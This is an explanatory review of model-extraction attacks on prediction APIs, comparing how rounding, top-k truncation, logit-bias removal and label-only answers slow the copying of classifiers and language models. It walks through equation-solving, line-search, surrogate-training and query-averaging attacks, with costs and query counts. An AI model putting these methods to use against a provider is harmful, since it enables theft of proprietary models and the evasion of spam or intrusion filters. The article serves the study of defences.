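# Restricting confidence scores and log-probabilities to prevent model extraction

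## What does a model's API reveal, and what can its provider withhold?

Companies that train machine-learning models often sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends an input, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns an answer, usually for a small fee per request. The provider keeps the model itself, meaning its architecture and the numbers it acquired in training (its weights). Model extraction means using the answers to copy the model's behaviour, weights or capabilities. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early demonstration against commercial services, lists several motives. An attacker may want to avoid paying per query, learn something about the private training data, or find inputs that get past a spam or fraud filter.

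How much an attacker learns from one request depends on how much detail the API returns. A photo classifier can return only the word "fox", "fox" with a probability, or a probability for every class to many decimal places. Honest customers can use the finer numbers, but those numbers also make the model easier to copy, so a provider may report less. Tramèr and colleagues called this approach "prediction API minimization". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions other defences, including monitoring for malicious queries, perturbing outputs and limiting access.

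### From logits to probabilities

A neural classifier ends by computing one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into fox, dog, cat and horse, and for one photograph it computes the logits 2.908, 1.961, 1.090 and 0. Their exponentials are 18.320, 7.106, 2.974 and 1, and the sum is about 29.4. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the confidence scores 0.6231, 0.2417, 0.1012 and 0.0340, which add up to one.

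If the network added 5 to all four logits, every exponential would grow by the same factor, which would cancel in the division and leave the scores unchanged. The scores therefore determine the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. Anyone who sees the scores 0.6231 and 0.2417 can take the natural logarithm of their ratio and get 0.947, the gap between the fox logit and the dog logit.

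A language model does the same thing on a larger scale, with tokens (words and word fragments) as its classes. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation as softmax(W · g(p)). The body of the network, g, turns the prompt p into a vector whose length is the model's hidden dimension, and the matrix W turns that vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 in GPT-4. The provider's software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

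With so many candidate tokens, most probabilities are tiny. APIs that report them give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A probability of 0.6231 becomes −0.473, and 0.0340 becomes −3.381. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share at that position, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

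Users can often adjust the computation through two settings, temperature and logit bias. Temperature divides every logit by a number t before the softmax. At t = 2 the four scores in the example become 0.443, 0.276, 0.178 and 0.103, which are closer together but in the same order. As t approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the text becomes predictable. With logit bias, the user picks tokens and an amount for the service to add to each one's logit. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, gives a range from −100 to 100 and notes that values at the ends should ban a token or force its selection.

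Logit bias has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model to a fixed set of answers, but it also changes which tokens rank highest. In the example, adding 2 to the logit for horse moves it from last place to second, with a probability of 0.206, just above dog's 0.199. A user whose API reports only the top two scores would then see the score for horse.

### What an answer can contain

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes five levels of access to a classifier. From least to most access, the API returns only the top label, the top label with its score, the labels and scores of the k most probable classes, the scores of all classes, or the raw logits. More access should generally make an attacker more effective.

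A language model's API reveals the least when it returns only sampled text. It may also return the log-probability of each generated token, and then the log-probabilities of the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI's API can return up to 20 of these alternatives per position, though support for its settings varies by model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logit vector.

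### What the attacker wants

To copy a target model, an attacker sends it inputs, collects its answers, and trains a second model, the surrogate, on the pairs. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of inputs the surrogate gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If the target mistakes a reddish dog for a fox, a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats the mistake, which lowers its accuracy. An attacker who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while one who plans to fool the target later and wants a copy to practice on cares more about fidelity.

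A hard label, which is just the name of the top class, is enough to make a training pair for either purpose, but scores add information to each pair. A label drawn from four classes carries at most two bits, whereas the full set of scores also shows, for example, that the model scored dog higher than horse for a fox. Training a student model to imitate a teacher's probabilities (or, for language models, its text) is called distillation, which includes training a surrogate on scores.

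Nobody can recover a model's exact weights from its answers alone, because different weights can produce the same answers. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Doubling the weights going into one unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. An attacker can at best find some member of the family of networks that behave identically, as Jagielski and colleagues explain. The realistic goal is functional equivalence, which means agreement with the target on every input up to numerical error. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), a paper on extracting deep ReLU networks, defines this tolerance as a relative difference between the two outputs of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

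Ordinary surrogate training does not produce a functionally equivalent copy. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small clothing-image classifier with the same random starting weights and the same random order of training data as the target, but fidelity still peaked at 93.7% on test images and 65.7% on uniformly random inputs. To get functional equivalence, an attacker has to calculate the weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an attacker can work out a unit's weights by comparing the slopes on either side of the point where that unit switches on. Measuring a slope means subtracting two nearly equal outputs. If a small step in the input moves a logit from 2.90800000 to 2.90800031, an API that reports two decimals returns the same value for both. *Navigating the Deep* therefore assumes that the attacker sees the complete raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

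Most people would want a large language model for its capabilities, such as reviewing contracts or writing working code. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates general extraction, which uses a broad and varied set of prompts, from targeted extraction, which uses carefully designed ones. Both need only the inputs and outputs of the original model (the teacher) to train a copy (the student). The attacker judges the student by how well it performs the tasks, so it doesn't need to word its answers as the teacher does, much less match the teacher's weights. Most of what the student needs is in the text. Log-probabilities may add to it, but the student can learn from a worked solution without them.

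### What the provider can withhold

Five restrictions recur in the literature and in practice:

- Label-only answers: the API returns the hard label and no score.
- Top-k truncation: it returns scores only for the k most probable classes or tokens.
- Rounding: it reports scores to a fixed number of decimals or bits.
- Removal of logit bias: users can no longer shift the logits of tokens they choose.
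- Removal of log-probabilities: a language model's API returns text and no numbers.

All APIs round their scores, but to different precisions. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that the prediction service BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon sixteen significant digits. As milder alternatives to removing logit bias, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens or refusing any request that combines it with log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after hearing of their attack. Adding noise is a separate kind of defence because it makes the reported scores wrong, whereas truncation and rounding make them incomplete.

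The photograph from earlier shows what three of the restrictions leave behind.

| The API returns | Fox | Dog | Cat | Horse | What an attacker can still work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (here four decimals) | 0.6231 | 0.2417 | 0.1012 | 0.0340 | Every logit difference, to within about 0.002 |
| Two decimals | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 | The cat–horse logit difference lies between 1.00 and 1.44 (true value 1.09) |
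| Top-2 | 0.6231 | 0.2417 | hidden | hidden | Cat and horse share the remaining 0.1352 |
| Label only | top class | hidden | hidden | hidden | Fox has a score of at least 0.25 |

Rounding probabilities loses the most information about the least likely classes. Two decimals are still enough to place the fox–dog logit difference between 0.92 and 0.98, a much narrower range than the one for cat and horse, because an error of 0.005 matters far more for a probability of 0.03 than for one of 0.62. In a language model, rounding to two decimals would reduce the probabilities of nearly all tokens in the vocabulary to zero. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimals loses much less information, since it still gives each probability to within about half a percent of its value, however small it is.

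Researchers have also proposed such restrictions against privacy attacks, though the subject here is copying the model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tested truncation, rounding and label-only answers against attempts to find out whether a record was in the training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, proposed rounding as a defense against attempts to infer sensitive facts about people from a model's scores.

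### Which answers reveal more

Some of these outputs can be ranked without experiments. If anyone who has output A can compute output B from it, then B reveals no more than A. An attacker who receives A can convert each answer to B and then run any attack that works on B, with the same queries and the same success.

Full scores therefore reveal at least as much as rounded scores or top-2 scores. All three reveal at least as much as the label alone, provided the label can still be determined from them. Rounded scores and top-2 scores each reveal something the other omits. Rounding to two decimals keeps the 0.03 for horse, which the top-2 scores leave out, while the top-2 scores keep the third and fourth digits of the fox score.

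An API that returns all the token probabilities reveals at least as much as one that returns only sampled text. An attacker with the probabilities can't compute which token the provider's software happened to draw, but can sample from the same distribution. An API with logit bias, a setting in the user's request, likewise reveals at least as much as the same API without it, because the user can leave the bias at zero.

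An attack that needs only labels works against any rounding or truncation that preserves the top label, and an attack that needs only text works whether or not the API also returns log-probabilities. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* against defences that obscured a classifier's scores to protect its training data. They pointed out that a classifier that gives out scores also gives out labels, so a defence that leaves the labels almost unchanged must also withstand label-only attacks. The same reasoning applies to model extraction.

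Rounding confidence scores hides which class came first only when it creates a tie for the top score. For example, 0.4312 and 0.4289 both round to 0.43, so an API that returns only the rounded scores doesn't show which class ranked higher. The API still reveals the label if it names the top class separately or sorts its list by the unrounded scores. Even without the label, a tie is somewhat useful to an attacker because it shows that the input is close to the boundary between two classes, which a label alone would not show.

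The ranking also compares answers one request at a time, but an attacker can send many requests. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the simple example of a two-class logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the input's features and converts it into a confidence score. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is that sum divided by the length of the vector w. An attacker who sees only labels can use extra queries to search for the smallest change to the input that flips the label. The size of that change gives the weighted sum behind the score, up to a constant factor that is the same for every input.

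## How much do rounding and label-only answers slow the copying of simple classifiers?

The logistic regression in that last example is one of the easiest models to copy when the API does return scores. Its confidence score is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), and rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which an attacker can compute from the score. The attacker also knows the input x, having chosen it, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant b. A model with d features has d weights, so d + 1 queries give d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution as long as none of them follows from the others.

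Tramèr and colleagues called this an equation-solving attack and tried it on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input. Their probabilities differed from the target's by less than a billionth in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set doesn't affect this cost, so a provider that spent heavily on data gets no extra protection from it.

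The attack extends to any model that ends in a softmax. A regression with several classes has a set of weights for each class, and the researchers found them with a standard optimizer after 260 queries on average. Small neural networks with 20 hidden units needed an average of 5,410 queries for more than 99.9% agreement, because they have more unknowns and the optimizer can settle on an imperfect solution. The researchers also closely copied their largest target, a face classifier with 412,160 parameters, using about 41,000 queries. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognizable images of all 40 people in the original model's training data, which would have taken around 800,000 queries through the API.

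Knowing the target model's type helps an attacker. When the researchers copied a 530-parameter regression as if it were a neural network, they used ten times as many queries and got 99.5% agreement instead of 100%. An attacker who is unsure of the type can try several on the same set of answers and keep the copy that fits best.

### Attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Amazon's service used logistic regression. Copying a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost seven cents. By default, Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. The researchers found the bin edges by searching for values where the score changed, then solved for the weights. For a model that predicted income from census data, the two steps took 1,485 queries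 and about two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents.

BigML offered decision trees, which need a different attack. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40, until the input reaches a leaf with a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so there are no equations to solve. But each leaf's score depends on the training records that ended up there, so the label and score together can identify the leaf. This works better for some trees than others. All 318 leaves of a tree trained on tax records had different label-score pairs, while the 193 leaves of a tree trained on a steak survey had only 28 distinct pairs.

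Suppose an attacker sends a red object of size 50 and notes the score. Changing the size to 0 or 100 changes the score, and a binary search finds that the changes happen at 40 and 60. Changing the color also changes the score, so this leaf of the decision tree covers red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. The attacker repeats the search on neighboring leaves until there are no new ones to find.

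This attack exactly recovered a 26-leaf BigML credit-risk tree in 1,722 queries. A faster version took 1,150 queries by mapping the tree from the top down. It worked because BigML accepted inputs with missing features and answered from the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed. For the tax-record tree, incomplete inputs reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. A provider can therefore slow this attack by refusing incomplete inputs, without changing its scores.

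### What rounding does to the equations

Rounding the probability p adds an error to each equation. A small change in p changes the log-odds by that amount divided by p(1 − p). Rounding to two decimals can move p by up to 0.005, which shifts the log-odds by about 0.02 when p is 0.5 and by about 0.5 when p is 0.99.

Take a model with two features, weights of 4 and −3, and b = 1. The API rounds its scores to two decimals.

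| Input (x₁, x₂) | True log-odds | True score | Reported score | Log-odds from reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0.9933 | 0.99 | 4.595 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.1192 | 0.12 | −1.992 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.2689 | 0.27 | −0.995 |

From the top three rows, the attacker calculates b = 0.995 and weights of 3.60 and −2.99. The estimate of the first weight is 10% too low because the score for (1, 0) was close to 1. If the attacker replaces that query with (−0.5, 0), the estimate becomes 3.98. The rounded scores are consistent with a first weight anywhere between 3.16 and 4.32 with the original query, but only between 3.88 and 4.08 with the replacement.

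More queries reduce the error further if the inputs differ. Different inputs near the boundary have different rounding errors, which partly cancel when the attacker fits the weights to all the answers at once. Repeating an input only returns the same rounded score. An attacker who can vary a feature smoothly can also search for the point where the reported score changes from 0.50 to 0.51. The true score there is 0.505, and about 20 queries locate the point to within a millionth of the range searched.

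Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the confidence scores of their multiclass regressions to between two and five decimals. With four or five decimals, the copies were as good as with no rounding, so BigML's rounding to five decimals did not hinder equation solving. With two or three, test error rose but stayed far below that of copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding. It makes more leaves share a score, and the attacker misses a split when the leaves on both sides of it have the same score. Extra queries near the split don't help, since the score is constant within each leaf. For two of the classification trees, the attack worked as well as before until the researchers rounded to two decimals, but for the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. Rounding confidence scores didn't affect the attack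 on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

### Copying from labels alone

In a two-class model, a hard label is the confidence score rounded to zero decimals, so an attacker can only search for inputs where the score crosses 0.5 and the label flips. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already shown how to find a linear classifier's weights from such inputs. They were studying spammers who want to get a message past a filter with as few changes as possible and can send test messages to learn which changes matter.

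Their method is a series of line searches, meaning searches along one feature at a time:

1. Start with one input from each class. Change the features of one to match the other, one by one, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Use binary search on that feature to find the boundary. In the two-feature example, with x₂ at 0, the boundary is at x₁ = −0.25.
3. Move a known distance away from the boundary along the same feature, for example 0.5, to x₁ = 0.25.
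4. Change another feature until the label flips again, which in the example happens at x₂ = 0.667. An increase of 0.667 in x₂ cancels an increase of 0.5 in x₁, so the second weight is 0.75 times as large as the first and has the opposite sign.
5. Repeat the fourth step for each remaining feature.

The attacker now knows that the weights and the constant are in the ratio 4 : −3 : 1, but not how large they are. A model with weights of 8 and −6 and a constant of 2 gives the same labels, although its score at (0, 0) is 0.88 instead of 0.73. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. A copy made from labels can therefore match every label and still give different confidence scores.

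Line search also needs features that vary smoothly, but many spam filters only register whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. They instead looked for a message that got through with close to the fewest possible changes. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 119,000 queries for one type of filter and 261,000 for the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000 queries.

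Tramèr and colleagues added a more flexible method, adaptive retraining. The attacker trains a surrogate on the target's labels for some random inputs, then picks new inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain. The attacker gets the target's labels for these, retrains the surrogate on all the data collected, and repeats. This also worked when the service itself converted categories into numbers. The Lowd–Meek search cannot be used in that case because the attacker no longer controls those numbers directly.

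The table compares the average number of queries with and without scores.

| Target | With scores | Labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, identical labels | 2,050 with Lowd–Meek | 50 times |
| Two-class logistic regression | 41, identical labels | 827 with adaptive retraining, over 99% agreement | 20 times |
| Multiclass regression | 260, identical labels | 26,000, over 99.9% agreement | 100 times |
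| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, 99.2% agreement | 20 times, for a worse copy |

Hiding the scores made copying these models 20 to 100 times as expensive but didn't prevent it, and the cost was still low. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 2,050 queries cost 21 cents, 26,000 cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost about $11. At roughly a tenth of a second per answer, copying even the neural network would take only about three hours.

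Whether the increase deters anyone depends on what they want the copy for. A customer who expects to make 10,000 predictions saves money if copying a multiclass regression takes 260 queries, but not if it takes 26,000. For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a label-only attack would save any money over paying for the service. Someone trying to get past an intrusion detector has more to gain than saved query fees, and might accept the higher price.

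### Later results

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) listed restricting scores and monitoring for suspicious queries as the two leading defences. Later work on simple classifiers mostly confirmed that labels alone are enough to copy them, and made the attacks more efficient.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that label-only extraction is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. The benefit of choosing is clearest for a classifier with a single feature and a single threshold. Locating the threshold to within an error of ε takes a number of random examples roughly proportional to 1/ε, while a binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 examples compared with about 10 queries.

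They used algorithms from that field to copy most linear two-class models with about 900 Amazon queries, which cost nine cents. They also improved adaptive retraining for kernel support vector machines, a type of classifier with curved boundaries, by a factor of 5 to 224. Tramèr and colleagues had not tried to copy decision trees from labels, and suspected that retraining would work badly on them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported that an adapted algorithm copied trees about as efficiently without scores as with them. Scores may therefore matter less for trees than the original attack suggested.

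Zheng and colleagues assumed that hiding scores would not stop a line search, so they had the API randomly flip some labels near the decision boundary. In tests on logistic regressions and small neural networks, this reduced the copies' agreement with the target on inputs near the boundary by up to 12%. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of the API's answers were still correct, so up to a fifth could be wrong. This harms honest users much more than a missing score does, and the attacker still gets a usable copy.

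The results for simple models apply only partly to larger ones. Calculating the weights from labels takes far more queries as networks grow. The attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) needs a number of queries proportional to 2ⁿ for a network with n neurons, a factor of about a million for 20 neurons. Training a surrogate avoids that calculation, and Jagielski and colleagues used it against an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. But choosing inputs near the boundary, which made labels so effective against linear models, gave little advantage over random inputs against 20-unit networks in 2016.

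## How much do rounding, top-k truncation and label-only answers slow the copying of deep classifiers?

VGG-16, an image network that researchers often use as a target, has more than 100 million weights. That is far too many to solve for with the equations that worked on logistic regression, so attackers instead train a surrogate to behave like the target on realistic inputs.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, described the best-known version of this attack. Their attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attack has three steps:

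1. Collect a large set of ordinary photographs, such as the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories.
2. Send some of them to the API and record the scores.
3. Take a network that already recognizes ImageNet's categories and train it further, until its scores match the recorded ones.

They tried this on four classifiers, which recognized 256 kinds of object, 200 species of bird, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. With 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, the copies reached between 82% and 96% of the targets' accuracy, although ImageNet's categories cover about 1% of the bird species and none of the disease grades. They also copied a commercial service that describes faces. After $30 worth of queries, the copy performed 76% to 82% as well as the service.

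The method also works on text. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) copied a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or not. After 19,200 queries, their surrogate gave the same label as the original on 84% of test reviews.

### Why scores teach more than labels

Surrogate training usually minimizes the cross-entropy between the target's scores p and the surrogate's scores q:

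L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + p_K ln q_K)

If the API returns only a hard label, the attacker sets p to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. In both cases, the slope of the loss with respect to the surrogate's logit for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ. Training lowers the logits with positive slopes and raises those with negative slopes.

In the earlier example of the fox photograph, the target scores are 0.6231, 0.2417, 0.1012 and 0.0340, and the surrogate starts by giving every class 0.25.

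| Slope for each logit | Fox | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores | −0.373 | +0.008 | +0.149 | +0.216 |
| Training on the label | −0.750 | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.250 |

When the surrogate trains on a photograph of a fox, the label pushes its outputs for dog, cat and horse down equally. The target's scores leave dog almost unchanged and push horse down more than cat, so the same photograph also gives the surrogate information about the other three animals. Training on scores stops correcting the surrogate once it matches the target, while training on the label continues until fox gets a probability of 1, which is higher than the target gave it.

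The difference grows with the number of classes, since the full list for 256 classes contains 255 independent numbers. It also grows when the query image belongs to none of the classes. A bird classifier given a photograph of a truck must still output a species, and that label may be nearly arbitrary. The full scores can show a weak resemblance to dozens of species, which gives the surrogate more to learn from. Orekondy and colleagues noticed that many of their image–answer pairs made no sense to a human reader, yet the copies did well on real photographs of those classes.

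### How much each restriction costs the attacker

Two later papers on distorting scores measured simpler restrictions for comparison. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) compared full scores with labels alone. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compared both of these and scores rounded to one decimal.

The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on the target's task, except where it gives fidelity. Figures in the *Knockoff Nets* row are relative to those for a copy made from full scores. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are public sets of small photographs, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

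| Target | Query images | Queries | Full scores | Rounded | Top-k | Labels only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 objects | General photographs | Several budgets | 1.00 | 0.99 (two decimals) | 0.91 (k = 2), 0.96 (k = 5) | 0.76–0.84 | Orekondy and colleagues, 2018 |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 50,000 | 78.7% | – | – | 0.2 points lower | Orekondy and colleagues, 2019 |
| 200 birds | ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.1% | – | – | Up to 23.4 points lower | Orekondy and colleagues, 2019 |
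| CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet | 50,000 | 87.3% | 86.9% (one decimal) | – | 83.5% | Tang and colleagues |
| CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet | 50,000 | 66.0% | 63.6% (one decimal) | – | 55.5% | Tang and colleagues |
| 256 objects | ImageNet | 50,000 | 83.0% | 79.5% (one decimal) | – | 72.5% | Tang and colleagues |
| 200 birds | ImageNet | 50,000 | 71.3% | 63.3% (one decimal) | – | 49.1% | Tang and colleagues |
| CIFAR10 | Held-out CIFAR10 images | 19,200 | 82% fidelity | – | – | 78% fidelity | Lee and colleagues |
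| MNIST | Held-out MNIST images | 300 images with scores, 19,200 with labels | 97% fidelity | – | – | 96% fidelity | Lee and colleagues |

Rounding to two decimals has almost no effect. With one decimal, the attacker loses less than half a point on CIFAR10, between two and four points on CIFAR100 and the 256-object classifier, and eight points on the bird classifier. Rounding to one decimal turns every score below 0.05 into zero, so if the target spreads its answer over 30 species at about 0.03 each, the attacker receives only zeros.

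Tang and colleagues tested an attack that tries to undo the rounding by replacing each rounded answer with the average of many score lists that round to it. On the bird classifier, this raised the copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 66.3%. However, they drew these lists from close to the true scores, which a real attacker wouldn't know, so 66.3% is probably an upper estimate.

Truncation slows copying more than rounding does, but most of the useful information is in the first few scores. In *Knockoff Nets*, adding the second-highest score to the label raised the copy's relative accuracy from around 0.8 to 0.91, and five scores out of 256 gave 0.96. The attackers treated every hidden score as zero. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the hidden classes might have worked slightly better.

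Of the three restrictions, only label-only answers slow copying much, and only for some targets. In the *ModelGuard* experiments, they lowered the copy's accuracy by amounts ranging from 4 points on CIFAR10 to 22 on birds. Fidelity also fell. With the best attack for each kind of answer, the copied bird classifier agreed with its target on 80% of test images when trained on scores and 58% when trained on labels.

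Another measure is how many more queries an attacker needs to make an equally good copy. Lee and colleagues found that a copy of their CIFAR10 classifier needed 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with labels to reach 78% agreement, a factor of four. Image services at the time charged $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so the cost would have risen from between $5 and $48 to between $19 and $192. On MNIST, a copy trained on labels for 19,200 images was still one percentage point worse than a copy trained on scores for 300, which is a factor of at least 64. This factor can make the restriction look more protective than it is, because when extra data barely improves a copy, closing even a small gap in quality takes many more queries.

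### What makes the gap large or small

The number of classes matters, but it doesn't fully explain how much label-only answers weaken a copy. In the *ModelGuard* results, they weakened it about as much on 100 classes as on 256, and twice as much on 200 bird species as on 256 kinds of object. Bird species resemble one another more than the object classes do, so the target's scores for similar species probably contain much of what the copy has to learn. The ImageNet query images are also less suitable for the bird classifier, since ImageNet shares 42% of the object classifier's classes but almost none of the bird classifier's. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the bird classifier differs from the object classifier in both ways.

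Better query images make each answer more useful. Orekondy and colleagues tried a pool of 2.2 million images that included the targets' own training photographs, but random selection from it was hardly better than random selection from ImageNet. They then had the attacker learn during the attack which categories of image were worth sending. On the bird classifier, this reached 68.3% accuracy after 10,000 queries, while random selection had needed 60,000 to do as well. The attacker favoured categories for which the target's top score was far above its second. Top-2 scores still reveal that margin, but label-only answers hide it, so the attacker would need another way to choose images.

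A larger query budget sometimes makes up for the missing scores. On CIFAR10, four times as many queries were enough when the query images came from the same source as the target's training data. In the *Knockoff Nets* experiment on 256 objects, label-only copies had 76% to 84% of the accuracy of full-score copies at every budget. A moderately larger budget probably would not close that gap, but the experiment does not show that the gap is permanent.

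A hard label leaves out more information when the target is less confident. If the top score is p, the absolute differences between the full scores and the hard label add up to 2(1 − p). For the fox photograph, this total is 0.75. If a target gives its top class 0.99, the total is only 0.02, so the scores are almost the same as the label. The small scores still reveal differences between logits, but cross-entropy training gives them almost no weight. In *Prediction Poisoning*, the total was typically around 1 on targets with many classes, which corresponds to a top score of about 0.5, so hiding the scores of those targets removed a lot of information.

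In *ModelGuard*, Tang and colleagues trained their targets with an additional set of unrelated pictures, using a method that encourages flat, unconfident scores on images outside the task. Most of the attacker's images are also outside the task, so the labels they get back may be less informative. This might partly explain why an attacker given only labels lost 3.8 points on CIFAR10 in *ModelGuard* and 0.2 in *Prediction Poisoning*, though the two papers also used different query images.

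Finally, a pretrained surrogate already detects edges, textures and shapes, and mostly has to learn how the target sorts them into classes. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the *Knockoff Nets* attack, assumed an attacker with a pretrained network and an API that always returned all the scores. According to a survey that covers this work, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even when the surrogate and target had different architectures, provided that both had started from pretrained networks. This condition is important to the low costs in *Knockoff Nets*, where all four targets began as ImageNet networks. Pretraining should reduce the number of examples the surrogate needs whether the API returns scores or only labels. Its effect on the gap between the two is less clear, because the *Knockoff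 Nets* comparison used a pretrained surrogate throughout.

These targets are old, which limits how far the results apply to current services. MNIST and CIFAR10 are small research data sets, and the CIFAR10 classifier that Lee and colleagues copied was only 75% accurate, compared with 93.7% for the one in *ModelGuard*. The object and bird classifiers are closer to a commercial product, since a company might well adapt a public network to its own few thousand photographs. We can infer little from them about a general model that accepts images and text and answers in sentences. The results suggest that label-only answers would hinder an attacker even more on a target with thousands of similar classes, but none of these experiments had more than 256 classes.

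Recent research still often gives the attacker full scores. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used *Knockoff Nets* and a second attack that trains on the scores returned by the API. The attacker had a fifth of the data set that also supplied the target's training examples. Results from such a test don't carry over directly to a service that returns only labels and receives unrelated images.

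### Labels as the limit of protection

Rounding, truncation and many defences that distort the scores leave the top label unchanged. An attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the top label, so Lee and colleagues treated label-only copying as the limit of the protection such defences can give.

Their own experiment illustrates the point, although distorting the scores of their CIFAR10 classifier also changed its top label on about 15% of images. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Attackers who tried to reverse the distortion, or to allow for it during training, got copies that agreed with the original on 10% to 22% of test images, while an attacker who ignored the scores got a copy that agreed on 78%. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues also found that discarding the scores could fully restore a copy's accuracy against defences that preserved the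 label.

In *ModelGuard*, Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically by running a label-only attack against rounding and four distorting defences that all preserved the label. The copy of the bird classifier reached 49.10% accuracy every time, the same as with an API that returned only labels, because the attacker trained on identical data each time. Against one of the distorting defences, an attacker who trusted the distorted scores reached only 32.1%. Testing only that attacker would have made the defence look 17 percentage points stronger than it was.

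A provider can get below the limit only by returning some wrong labels. One defence in the comparison did this for images that looked unfamiliar, which lowered the bird classifier's own accuracy by one percentage point. It reduced the label-only copy's accuracy to 27.3%, but an attacker who used the scores still got 52.1%.

The limit itself depends on how well attackers use labels. Tang and colleagues also tested an attack that sends several slightly altered versions of each image, for instance rotated or shifted, and averages the answers. If seven of ten versions come back as "fox" and three as "dog", the attacker can train on 0.7 and 0.3, a rough substitute for the hidden scores. This takes several queries per image, but it raised the accuracy of label-only copies on all four targets:

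| Target | Full scores, best attack | Labels, one answer per image | Labels, averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 87.9% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| 256 objects | 83.0% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| 200 birds | 71.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% |

On CIFAR100, averaging recovered more than half of what the attacker had lost with the scores. On birds, it recovered less than a fifth.

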